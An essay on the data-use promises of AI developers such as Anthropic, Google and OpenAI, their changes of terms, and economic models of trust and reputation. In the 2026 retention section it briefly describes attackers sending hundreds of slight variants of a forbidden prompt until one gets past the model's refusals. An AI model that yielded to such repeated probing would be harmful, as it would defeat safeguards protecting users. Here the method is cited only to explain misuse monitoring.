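# Trust in AI developers as a public good: data promises, broken trust and commercial incentives

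## What AI companies promise about customers' data

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to artificial intelligence models that run on computers they control. To use a model, a customer has to send it data, such as a question about a rash, a draft contract or program code. The developer then holds a copy, at least briefly, and can delete it, keep it, let employees read it, pass it on, or use it to train the next model. Because customers care which of these happens, developers publish data-use promises, which are statements of what they will and will not do with customers' data.

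A developer is trusted when others rely on it to keep its promises about customers' data, and trustworthy when it keeps them. Because customers can rarely check, they may trust a developer that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. Competitors may also partly share trust. Customers who cannot tell one AI developer from another will judge them as a group, so one company's misconduct may lose its rivals business, while its honesty may bring them some. To that extent trust resembles a public good, which one party can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can easily be excluded. To judge how much reason a developer has to keep its promises, one first needs to know fairly exactly what it promised.

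### Training, retention, human review and sharing

Data-use promises cover four main things, and a company can be strict about one of them while leaving itself a free hand with another.

Training uses customers' data to adjust a model, so the data has a diffuse effect on later versions. It is the hardest use to undo. A person who switches off training in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, stops the future use of their chats, but according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

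AI companies vary widely in how long they store what customers type and what the model answers, which is called the retention period. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, and for three years if a human reviewer had looked at them. Meta said only that it would keep information for "as long as we need it to provide our Products", or to meet legal and protective needs. Some businesses have agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer stores no prompts or answers after processing them.

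Whether employees or contractors read a conversation is a separate question from how long the company stores it. Google warned Gemini users not to enter "any data you would not want a reviewer to see". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows narrower access to conversations with the company's most capable models. Staff cannot read stored conversations by default, and a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged possible harm.

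A promise not to share data with others depends on who counts as part of the company. GitHub, a widely used site for storing program code, belongs to Microsoft. It reserves the right to share data from its Copilot coding assistant with its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, but promises not to give the data to independent AI companies for their models. Customers who think of GitHub and Microsoft as separate firms may expect more protection than this promise gives.

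### Who gets which promise

An AI company usually makes different promises to different customers. Individuals use its chatbot or coding assistant under consumer terms, while organisations buy business accounts. Programmers can also connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), and API use generally falls under business terms even when the programmer works alone.

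Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover both business accounts and API keys. Under these terms, as reproduced by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." A business can waive this by joining an opt-in programme. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* contain the same sentence and a promise to treat schools' content as confidential. Anthropic can amend the school terms, but changes take effect 30 days after it posts them and do not apply retroactively.

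Anthropic trains on consumers' chats, by contrast, unless they switch the setting off. Even then, an excerpt from the May 2026 privacy policy, also on ConductAtlas, allows the company to use chats it has flagged for safety review and material that users have reported.

GitHub also treats individual and business customers differently. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), dated 25 March, gave a month's notice that GitHub would train on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot unless users opted out. The Business and Enterprise versions stayed exempt. GitHub does not train on private code "at rest" (in storage), but a hurried reader could miss that code from the same private project becomes available for training when an individual subscriber works on it with Copilot and has not opted out. In response, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction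 Data Usage Policy* bars anyone from using a personal Copilot plan on university code without first switching training off and getting written approval.

Businesses that pay for software are not always exempt from having their data used to improve it. Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track projects and keep internal documents. In the contract terms for its AI features, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use customers' inputs or outputs to train or improve those features "across customers". According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, since 17 August 2026 it has used what it calls metadata to improve its products for everyone, after removing names and other direct identifiers. This metadata includes common phrases and topics that Atlassian extracts from searches and from conversations with its AI assistant. Atlassian excludes some customers altogether, such as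 government bodies, but among the rest only those on the Enterprise plan can opt out. A separate setting controls whether Atlassian uses the text of documents and work items. It is on by default for the two cheaper plans and off for the two more expensive ones, and any customer's administrator can change it.

### The Stanford study of six developers

The most careful comparison of consumer terms is by King and colleagues at Stanford University. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. For each company, they collected the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and any linked documents that covered the chatbot, then opened a new account to collect the policies shown at sign-up. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against the principles of the California Consumer Privacy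 Act, a state law that binds all six companies, and a second team member reviewed all the coding. They did not use language models because they did not trust them to be accurate.

The main results for consumer chatbots, with Anthropic's later change of terms included, were these:

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
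| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin because its written policies did not mention the subject. The researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot that Amazon might keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The entry for Google's opt-out is also less certain than the table suggests, since the researchers elsewhere count Google among the companies without a clear way to opt out. Every developer, including those with a "No" in the last column, seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, chiefly for safety investigations or quality checks.

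Business customers got more protection than consumers. OpenAI, for instance, did not train on organisations' data unless they opted in. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system, in which businesses get this protection by default and consumers must ask for it or cannot get it.

Where companies publish their promises may matter as much for trust as the promises themselves. The researchers had to read six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats. In nearly every case, they found practices in a secondary policy or a help page that the main privacy policy left out. Most of the companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary policies, so a developer could alter an important detail without most customers hearing about it.

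The study examined only companies' documents, so it could not show whether any company did something its documents ruled out. Where a company wrote that it "may" train on chats, the study generally assumed that it did.

### Broken promises, vague promises and changed promises

A breach of promise occurs when a company uses data in a way it said it would not. This differs from a security breach, in which an intruder takes the data. The company may have been careless or broken a security commitment, but it has not itself used the data in a way it had ruled out. A breach of promise also differs from a revision of terms, in which the company changes its promise for the future, with or without clear notice. The law sets some limits on changing terms without clear notice. To tell a breach of promise from a revision, one has to compare what the company did with the wording in force when the customer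 handed over the data.

Customers and companies sometimes interpret a loosely worded policy differently. In 2024, customers of Slack, the workplace messaging service, came to believe that it was training AI models on their messages. Slack's policy did allow it to use some customer data to develop "non-generative AI/ML models", meaning older kinds of machine learning that do not write text. In an interview for ITPro's *We've had a lot of education over the last few weeks*, Peter Doolan, Slack's chief customer officer, blamed confusion between these models and generative AI, and said that Slack never trained a large language model on customers' data.

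That answered one complaint but not another. Some customers cared less about the kind of model than about having to opt out to keep their business's data from being used, a rule that users on social media called "unacceptable". In response to the protest, Slack rewrote the policy more clearly and spent weeks explaining it to customers, but as far as ITPro could tell, it kept the opt-out rule. On this evidence, Slack did not break a promise, but many of its customers had misread the one it made.

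### Anthropic's change of consumer terms in 2025

Anthropic's treatment of consumer chats is a clearer case of revision. When it announced the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, the company described privacy as one of its "core constitutional principles". It said that it did not train generative models on users' data without explicit permission, and that it had so far "not used any customer or user-submitted data" to train them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted the passage the same day. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) also quotes it, with the comment "Even Apple can't say that."

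The formal policy was less absolute. A version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* from before the 2025 change allowed the company to use chats that its systems had flagged for safety review. Once Anthropic had detached these chats from the user's identity, it could use them to train safety classifiers and "internal generative models".

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic said it would start training on the chats and coding sessions of people with Free, Pro and Max accounts if they allowed it. It would store the data of those who agreed for five years and keep the existing 30-day period for those who refused. Business, government and education accounts were exempt, as was the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to decide. After that, they had to make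 a choice to continue using Claude.

Anthropic presented the change as a choice for users. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in online terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, because users could choose but training was switched on by default. Stanford HAI's article *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) called the change "quiet", which seems unfair because Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up.

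The change also does not look like a breach. Anthropic announced it in advance and applied it only to new or resumed chats, and critics objected to the new default, not to secret use of old conversations. The case is less clear for chats begun under the old promise, which came under the new terms if the user resumed them. The 2024 statement described what Anthropic had done and was doing, but made no commitment about later years. Customers who took the talk of constitutional principles as a permanent pledge understandably read more into it than the company had written.

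By November 2026, the announcement on Anthropic's website no longer contained the sentence about never having used customers' data. It still had the sentence about explicit permission, along with a label pointing to the updated terms. The missing sentence covered the period up to June 2024, so a later policy change could not have made it false, and its removal is not evidence of a breach. But anyone who wants to compare the old statement with the new terms now has to rely on copies that other people saved.

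Anthropic kept the change, and customers' reaction to it is hard to measure. The research firm EMARKETER reported that some Reddit users found the five-year storage heavy-handed and were reconsidering the service. This shows that some users were annoyed, but it is little evidence of how many left.

### The retention dispute of 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required users to let it store their prompts and answers for 30 days, even if their organisations had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Its *Service Specific Terms* said that the rule "supersedes any modified retention commitments". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* stressed this point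 to corporate buyers.

This too was a revision. Organisations with zero-retention agreements kept them for every older model, and the rule applied only to data they chose to send to the new one. But a bank that had negotiated zero retention could not have it with Anthropic's best generally available model.

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the requirement, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), which relayed a report in The Verge. Financial, medical and legal firms had been unable to adopt the new models at all, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic relaxed the requirement at the start of September, after talks with more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system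 that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control, and offered eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. Anthropic added that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". The promise about the future goes beyond anything in the 2024 statement to consumers.

Customer pressure was probably not the only cause, since OpenAI had announced its own zero-retention arrangement the month before. The retreat was also partial. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set 30-day retention as the default for these models and allowed Anthropic to modify or withdraw the temporary exemption.

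### Why customers cannot see whether a company keeps its promise

In all these disputes, customers were reacting to what a company had published, and they could not observe its conduct in the same way. Customers can judge most of what they buy from an AI company by using it. They notice when a model is slow, and a lawyer who checks a summary against the contract will find the mistakes. But the model's answer reads the same whether the developer deleted the prompt a second later, stored it for five years or had a contractor read it. Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and a data-use promise fits that description well.

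Training leaves only a faint trace. It happens later, on the developer's machines, and mixes one customer's text with an enormous quantity of other material. King and colleagues point out that isolating the effect of any particular piece of training data is practically impossible. If a later model shows a good grasp of a firm's pricing method, it might have learned the method from the firm's own prompts, found it on a public web page, or worked it out from general knowledge. Planting a unique invented text in the data and looking for it in later models can sometimes expose training, but such tests can't show whether a server kept a file or an employee opened it. When King and colleagues surveyed the rules in 2025, developers in the United States had little duty to tell outsiders what they trained on.

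A company can give customers ways to check how it handles their data. Anthropic records every time a reviewer opens data retained under its 30-day rule, in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and eligible organisations can add their own audit logs. Storing the data in the customer's cloud account goes further, because a bank can then see what is stored and control who reads it. Willing advises buyers to also ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, usage records and safety signals, and who can access the underlying systems. The bank can cover these points in a contract, but it still cannot verify for itself that the developer holds no other copy.

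## What makes trust in AI developers a public good

### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

A bank that sends data to a developer is trusting the developer if it cannot check whether the developer has kept a second copy. In *Social Capital and Economic Performance*, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2002) describes trust in terms of what people expect others to do when they must choose their own action before they can observe anyone else's. He includes cases where they may never find out what the others did, as with many data-use promises. Philosophers still disagree about what trust is, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, but Dasgupta's account is adequate for discussing companies and their customers.

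Trust is also specific to an action. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, quotes the formula "A trusts B to do X". A law firm may trust a developer not to train on its contracts and still doubt that it deletes them after 30 days. Dasgupta separates trust, which concerns motives and incentives, from confidence, which concerns ability. Customers lack confidence in a company's security if they fear that an intruder will steal their chats, but they lack trust if they fear that the company will break its promise not to train on them.

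Good character helps to make a company trustworthy, but incentives also matter. Furlong quotes Dasgupta's earlier remark that, given certain incentives, "even a trustworthy person can be relied upon to be untrustworthy". Customers care about how a company behaves, so scrupulous managers are little use to them if the company breaks its promises whenever that is profitable.

A company's reputation is what others believe about it based on what they have seen it do. Dasgupta (1988), in *Trust as a Commodity*, treats reputation as an asset that a company builds by giving up immediate gains to earn more later. Dishonest people also invest in reputation, and the paper shows that they and honest people may both behave honestly, for different motives. A company that is waiting until a breach is worthwhile would also have a clean record, so such a record is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

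### When trust is worth having

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. Misplaced trust mostly benefits people who dupe others. One of her examples is Bernard Madoff, whose clients lost the billions of dollars they entrusted to him and would have been better off trusting less. Misplaced mistrust also does harm, as when parents who wrongly feared the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill describes her aim as "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy".

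If trust in AI developers is a good at all, it is one only where developers deserve it, so opinion polls are a poor guide. In a KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, which Fast Company Middle East reported, 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI. The finding describes attitudes and doesn't show whether any particular developer deserves the wariness. O'Neill points out that trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust, since untrustworthy people have to hide what they are.

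### The two tests of a public good

Street lighting is a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude others from it. A sandwich meets neither condition, and fish in the open sea meet only the second, since anyone may catch them but each catch leaves fewer. Economists call a resource like these fish a common-pool resource, or a commons. Companies tend to supply too little of a public good because they cannot charge everyone who benefits, and to overuse a commons because others bear most of the damage.

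Trust has some features of a public good. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, observed that people who could not rely on each other's word would need costly sanctions and guarantees, and would miss many deals that would have benefited both sides. Yet trust is hard to buy directly, and Arrow suspected that the idea of buying it was inconsistent. Although a developer can pay for auditors and advertisements, it cannot pay a hospital to believe it. Arrow did allow that trust can be bought indirectly, since a trusted employee earns more. Similarly, a developer that customers trust can probably charge more, which gives it some private reason to deserve that trust.

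Dasgupta accepts that people invest too little in trust because some of the benefit goes to others, but he denies that this makes trust a public good. He describes a network effect: "she trusts you, now you trust me, so she now trusts me". These benefits pass through particular relationships, as when a clinic trusts a developer because it knows a hospital that does, whereas a public good also benefits people who have no connection with whoever produced it. Whether trust in AI developers is a public good therefore depends on how far its benefits spread, which varies with the meaning of "trust in AI".

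### Company reputation, industry reputation and general reliance

| What people may mean by trust in AI | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone easily exclude others? | Closest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's reputation | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| The industry's shared reputation | Yes, if the use is dishonest | No | Commons |
| Society's ability to rely on AI services | No | No | Public good |

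A company's own reputation is mostly private property. A rival cannot lawfully sell its chatbot under Anthropic's name, and doing so would take some of Anthropic's customers. Dasgupta (2005), in *The Economics of Social Capital*, gives the example of an owner who wants to sell a firm on retirement. If customers deal only with firms with clean reputations, nobody will buy a firm that has been dishonest, so even an owner about to leave has reason to stay honest. The argument depends on customers refusing to deal with dishonest firms. Dasgupta notes another stable outcome, in which nobody maintains a reputation.

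The industry's reputation is harder to classify. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that firms share a kind of commons when one firm's actions can harm the others. Megyesi and Mike (2016), in *Organising collective reputation*, reach a similar view after studying two groups of Hungarian winemakers, and compare collective reputation to a communal pasture. By contrast, *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good, whose level depends on whoever contributes least, just as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

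Both descriptions seem right, for different uses of the reputation. A developer that wins a sale because customers think well of AI companies doesn't reduce that good opinion if it is honest, but may deplete it if it then breaks its promise. The commons is therefore the more useful comparison for studying broken promises.

Society's ability to rely on AI services is the strongest candidate for a public good. In *AI and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "social trust" for being able to count on strangers' behaviour without knowing them or their motives. Where developers generally keep their promises, a small firm can paste a contract into a chatbot without paying a lawyer to negotiate terms with the developer, and this doesn't reduce other firms' ability to do the same. A developer can refuse someone an account, but it cannot easily stop that person from benefiting when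 a doctor or an employer uses AI safely. New developers also benefit, because customers already take such promises seriously.

Dasgupta warns that trust is fragile, because people's trust in one another depends partly on their trust in whoever enforces agreements. If trust erodes in one place, it may erode in others too. He suggests this is one reason doctors and lawyers have had strict codes of conduct and powerful guild rules. AI developers have no codes or rules as old or as strict as these.

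### Five companies and one breach

A simple example shows why a shared reputation is hard to protect. Suppose five equal companies share trust worth $10 billion in future profits, $2 billion each, and any one of them would destroy all of it by breaking a promise. One company can gain $3 billion by training on data it promised to leave alone. It would lose its own $2 billion of trust and come out $1 billion ahead. The other four would lose a total of $8 billion, so the five together would be $7 billion worse off.

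More generally, suppose *n* equal companies share trust worth *T*, and a breach gains the offender *G*. The breach pays the offender if *G* is greater than *T*/*n* and harms the companies as a group if *G* is less than *T*. In the example, every gain between $2 billion and $10 billion meets both conditions. A single company that owned all the trust would turn down any gain below $10 billion, but with ten companies, a gain of just over $1 billion would be enough to tempt one of them.

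Suspicion among the companies makes a breach more tempting. Suppose one company already holds the data and thinks there is an even chance that a rival will commit a breach anyway. The expected value of its $2 billion share of the trust is then only $1 billion, so a smaller gain is enough to tempt it.

The same problem discourages good conduct. Suppose a company spent $3 billion on a system that let customers verify that their data had been deleted, and this raised the value of the shared trust by $10 billion. If the company's own share of that benefit were $2 billion, it would lose $1 billion on the system. Dasgupta expects this kind of underinvestment.

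A penalty of a little over $1 billion would make the breach in the example unprofitable. The penalty would have to be $8 billion to make the offender bear the whole loss to the other companies. Even that amount leaves out customers, who may suffer when a developer misuses their data or when they give up a useful service because they no longer trust anyone to provide it.

The example is crude in other ways. A real breach would probably destroy only part of an industry's trust. Jean Tirole's model of collective reputation and studies of actual spillovers give a better idea of how much. People in companies may also care about more than money. Dupont and Karpoff (2025) model how social disapproval and a bad conscience restrain cheating, alongside the law and the market. If these motives are strong among AI developers, there should be fewer breaches than the arithmetic implies.

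### Mistaken trust, distinguishable companies and secret breaches

The example assumes that the companies deserved their $10 billion of trust. If one of them had been training on confidential data all along, part of the $10 billion would have come from customers paying for protection they did not get. Exposing the company would cost it money but help its customers. Misplaced trust may pass both tests of a public good, since any number of people can share a false belief, but it is not good for the people who hold it.

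People with mistaken beliefs about trust lose an amount of income similar to that associated with not going to college, according to Naked Capitalism's *Whom to Trust* (2016), a column by researchers who study such mistakes. The finding comes from survey data about individuals, so it can only suggest what businesses lose by misjudging AI developers.

Customers know OpenAI from Google by name, but they have difficulty telling how each handles data, so news of a breach at one may reasonably lower their opinion of a rival that faces the same temptations. In *The AI trust crisis*, the blogger Ben Werdmuller (2023) blamed the group and singled out one member, writing that AI companies, "and particularly OpenAI", had a crisis of trust with the public. O'Neill thinks it lazy to condemn a whole profession for one scandal, as commentators did with auditors after Enron collapsed. Judging AI companies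 as a group is less lazy when customers have little other evidence.

If customers could judge each company's conduct separately, the four honest companies in the example would keep their $8 billion. The offender would still gain $3 billion and lose $2 billion, so the breach would still be profitable. Separate judgement deters the offender only if its own reputation is worth more than an equal share of the common one. That seems likely, because customers who leave a dishonest company can move to an honest one. If the offender's own reputation were worth $4 billion, it would lose more from the breach than the $3 billion it gained. Trust would then be more of a private asset and less of a public good, and customers would be safer.

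A shared reputation can also strengthen the incentive to invest in quality. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, model firms that sell under one brand name and whose customers cannot fully tell them apart. The firms are tempted to free-ride on each other's efforts, but they sometimes have more reason to invest in quality than they would under separate brands, for instance when quality control is the main concern and the group starts with a low reputation. AI developers use separate brands, so the result applies to them only loosely.

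A breach that stays secret does not reduce trust, because trust depends on what people believe. In the example, the offender keeps both its $3 billion gain and its $2 billion of trust, and the other companies lose nothing. The harm falls on the customers, whose trust is now misplaced. The prospect of secrecy also makes smaller breaches attractive. A company certain of exposure would not give up $2 billion of trust for a $500 million gain, but it would be tempted if it put the chance of exposure below a quarter.

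### Whether distrust is useful

Distrust can be useful too, because it makes buyers careful. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem* calls public distrust a rational response to the behaviour of some AI companies. Wary customers have also won protection, and their reluctance probably helped persuade Anthropic to relax its 30-day storage rule in 2026. Careful buyers may also help careless ones. If a bank's auditors exposed a developer's false claim about deleting data, customers who had never read the terms would benefit. Checking developers' claims is therefore partly a public good itself, and customers probably do too little of it.

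O'Neill could accept nearly all of this, since she wants people to both place and refuse trust intelligently. But checking gives a developer a reason to behave well only if buyers are prepared to trust a company that passes. A developer gains nothing by honesty if customers will distrust it anyway, and loses nothing by a breach if they will trust it anyway. Each company in the example stands to lose $2 billion only because customers' trust responds to what they learn about its conduct.

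Distrust also burdens some customers more than others. A bank that distrusts a developer can negotiate contract terms, audit rights and storage under its own control. Someone with a question about a rash lacks that bargaining power, so she can only take the risk or not ask.

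## The reputational argument for expecting promises to be kept

The five-company example set each company's share of the trust at $2 billion. In practice, that value comes from future sales. A developer that breaks its data-use promises may lose customers it could otherwise expect to return, so even one that cares only about money has some reason to be honest. Economists worked out this argument in the 1980s for products such as washing machines and hamburgers, where buyers discover the quality only after paying.

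### Why repeat business can keep a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, deliberately assumed that no court would enforce a seller's promise. They also assumed that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake, and that customers could punish a cheat only by taking their business elsewhere. They made this punishment as severe as possible by assuming that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by their next purchase, and none ever again pays it for quality they cannot check in advance.

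A firm keeps its promise only if the profit it would lose on later sales is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only covers the cost of production, so an honest firm has no future profit to lose and does better by cheating. The price therefore has to be higher than cost to keep firms honest, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra that customers pay to "protection money".

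Such profits attract new firms. Klein and Leffler expect competition to use up the profits by leading firms to spend them on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive shopfront. This spending serves as collateral. An asset that is easy to sell or rent out is poor collateral, which matters for AI companies because they put a lot of money into data centres. The rocket company SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in 2026, agreed data centre deals with Anthropic and Google together worth $2.15 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A developer in that position could lose many of its chatbot's customers and still earn money from its computers.

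Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied sellers who can gain by cutting quality before buyers notice. Shapiro's earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a formula for the premium they must earn to stay honest. If an honest service costs *c* per customer, a dishonest one costs *c*₀, and *r* is the interest rate for the time between purchases, the price must be at least *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀). For example, if an honest service costs $100 a year, a dishonest one costs $60, and interest is 10 per cent, the price must be at least $104. That assumes buyers always notice dishonesty after a year. If the chance of noticing is only one in ten each year, the premium grows tenfold and the price must be at least $140. The premium grows without limit as the chance of noticing approaches zero, and data-use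 promises are close to that extreme.

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, addressed the further problem that the people running a firm may soon move on. An online summary, *Kreps (1990)* (2016), sets out his argument as a game in which a buyer first decides whether to trust a seller. Without trust, both get nothing. If the buyer trusts the seller and the seller is honest, each gets 1. If the seller abuses the trust, the seller gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. In a single round the seller would abuse the trust, so the buyer withholds it. If the game is repeated for ever, an honest seller gets 1 in every round, while a dishonest one gets 2 once and then nothing. The seller does at least as well by being honest if it values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

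Kreps then replaced the long-lived seller with a series of owners, each of whom runs the firm for one round and sells its name to the next. An honest owner earns 1 and gets back the price of the name. A dishonest owner earns 2 but is left with a worthless name, so honesty is more profitable if the name sells for more than 1. As with Dasgupta's retiring owner, this works only if customers trust a name whose owners have all been honest and avoid it once one has cheated.

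### When a breach of promise pays

One condition captures most of this. Suppose a company is deciding whether to break a data-use promise once, and let

- *g* be its gain from the breach, in today's money;
- *p* be the chance that customers discover the breach;
- *s* be the share of its business that it then loses;
- *π* be its yearly profit if it stays honest;
- *δ* be the discount factor, meaning the value to the company today of a dollar it will receive next year;
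- *F* be the legal cost of discovery, such as fines, damages and lawyers' fees.

An honest company expects to earn *π* next year, which is worth *δπ* today, then *δ*²*π* for the year after, and so on. These amounts add up to *πδ*/(1 − *δ*). If customers discover a breach, the company loses a share *s* of this sum, which is its reputational penalty, and also pays *F*. Because this happens with probability *p*, a company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

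*g* < *p*[*sπδ*/(1 − *δ*) + *F*].

For example, a company with *π* = $2 billion, *δ* = 0.8, *s* = 0.1, *F* = $0.2 billion and *p* = 0.3 has future profits worth $8 billion today. Losing a tenth of them would cost $0.8 billion, and the legal cost brings the total to $1 billion. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost is $0.3 billion, so a breach is profitable only if it gains the company more than that. If *δ* is 0.5, those future profits are worth only $2 billion today, and the threshold falls to $0.12 billion.

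These figures are invented, but varying them shows which assumptions matter most:

| Assumptions | Gain above which a breach pays |
|---|---|
| As in the first example | $0.30 billion |
| The company values the future less (*δ* = 0.5) | $0.12 billion |
| Discovery is unlikely (*p* = 0.05) | $0.05 billion |
| Discovery is certain (*p* = 1) | $1.00 billion |
| More customers leave (*s* = 0.3) | $0.78 billion |
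| There is no legal cost (*F* = 0) | $0.24 billion |
| Everyone finds out and leaves, with no legal cost (*p* = 1, *s* = 1, *F* = 0) | $8.00 billion |

The last row uses Klein and Leffler's assumptions about customers. Their argument is strong if those assumptions hold, but a company in the first row has less than 4% as much incentive to be honest as one in the last row.

The formula assumes that discovery, if it happens, is immediate, that lost customers never return, and that profits stay constant. It also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, although a company that misuses more data probably runs a greater risk. It further assumes that customers never wrongly accuse an honest company, and that the company ignores both its conscience and any damage to its rivals. Some of these assumptions make honesty look more profitable than it is and others less, so the formula is more useful for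 identifying where people disagree than for predicting what any real company will do.

### Customers would find out

A breach does not show in the model's answers, so *p* may be very low. Delayed discovery weakens the deterrent further. Shapiro (1982) argued in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. If the company in the first example expected discovery to take three years, the threshold would fall from $0.3 billion to about $0.15 billion.

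But customers don't have to catch the company themselves. Training on forbidden data usually requires several people to cooperate, and managers cannot be sure that all of them will keep quiet. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an inquiry by employees of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its engineers noticed a potential problem in the weeks before a product launch in August 2026, while SpaceX was buying the company. The report suggests that employees sometimes ask awkward questions about data and that journalists may hear of it, though it is not evidence that a breach took place.

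A bank with audit rights and its own copy of the access logs is much more likely than a consumer to discover that a developer has broken a data promise. The bank's checks also protect consumers, but only if the developer handles everyone's data in the same systems. A developer that keeps consumers' data separate could break its promise only to the people least able to notice. The argument is probably weakest in assuming that someone would discover a secret breach, which depends on the available detection methods.

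### Customers would care

People who ask a chatbot for recipes may not care much if they learn that the developer trained on their conversations after promising not to. Most people will never suffer harm that they can trace to such training. Many consumers have left training switched on, so they may not think it does them much harm.

This objection seems right about some breaches but not others. A person who doesn't mind a developer training on her conversations may mind a contractor reading her questions about a rash. A breach is also evidence about the company's character. If a developer lied about training, customers have reason to doubt what it says about deletion and human review, and they may leave for that reason even if the training itself did not bother them.

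Businesses have more reason to care, because they hold other people's secrets. A law firm that lets a developer misuse a client's documents may be breaking its own promise to the client, even if no harm results. Firms that went without Anthropic's newest models because of an openly announced storage rule would presumably react at least as strongly to a secret breach. Developers' two-tier terms suggest that they expect this reaction. Measured reactions to real misconduct are a better guide than such guesses, and they vary more than the theory assumes.

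A developer that sells to both consumers and businesses under one name also risks its business sales when it deceives consumers. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) extends Klein and Leffler's model to firms with several products. In the extended model, a firm can stretch its reputation across products only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Google might meet this condition through web search, but Anthropic has no obvious equivalent. In any case, a bank's compliance officer might decide that a company that lied to consumers of a product the bank doesn't use is still likely to honour a negotiated contract.

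### Customers could leave

An unhappy consumer can open an account with a rival in minutes, and some coding tools let programmers choose among several developers' models. The investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that xAI's Grok models had been "broadly used" but that their popularity "collapsed" earlier in the year. Users were evidently able to leave, though this is one investor's impression and they may have left for reasons unrelated to trust.

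Leaving is difficult for others. A consumer may lose saved chats and a service that has adapted to her preferences. A company that has built software on a model must test the replacement, rewrite its instructions to the model, retrain staff and get the new supplier through its legal and security reviews. Switching also doesn't recover data that the old developer has already used. And it is pointless if the alternatives look no more trustworthy, so when the whole industry has a poor reputation, the least trustworthy developers keep customers they would otherwise lose.

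A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX illustrates how even a large company can find it hard to avoid dealing with a company it distrusts. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to the tool. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had a record of violating contracts. It alleged that Twitter had broken an agreement after Musk bought it, and said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed.

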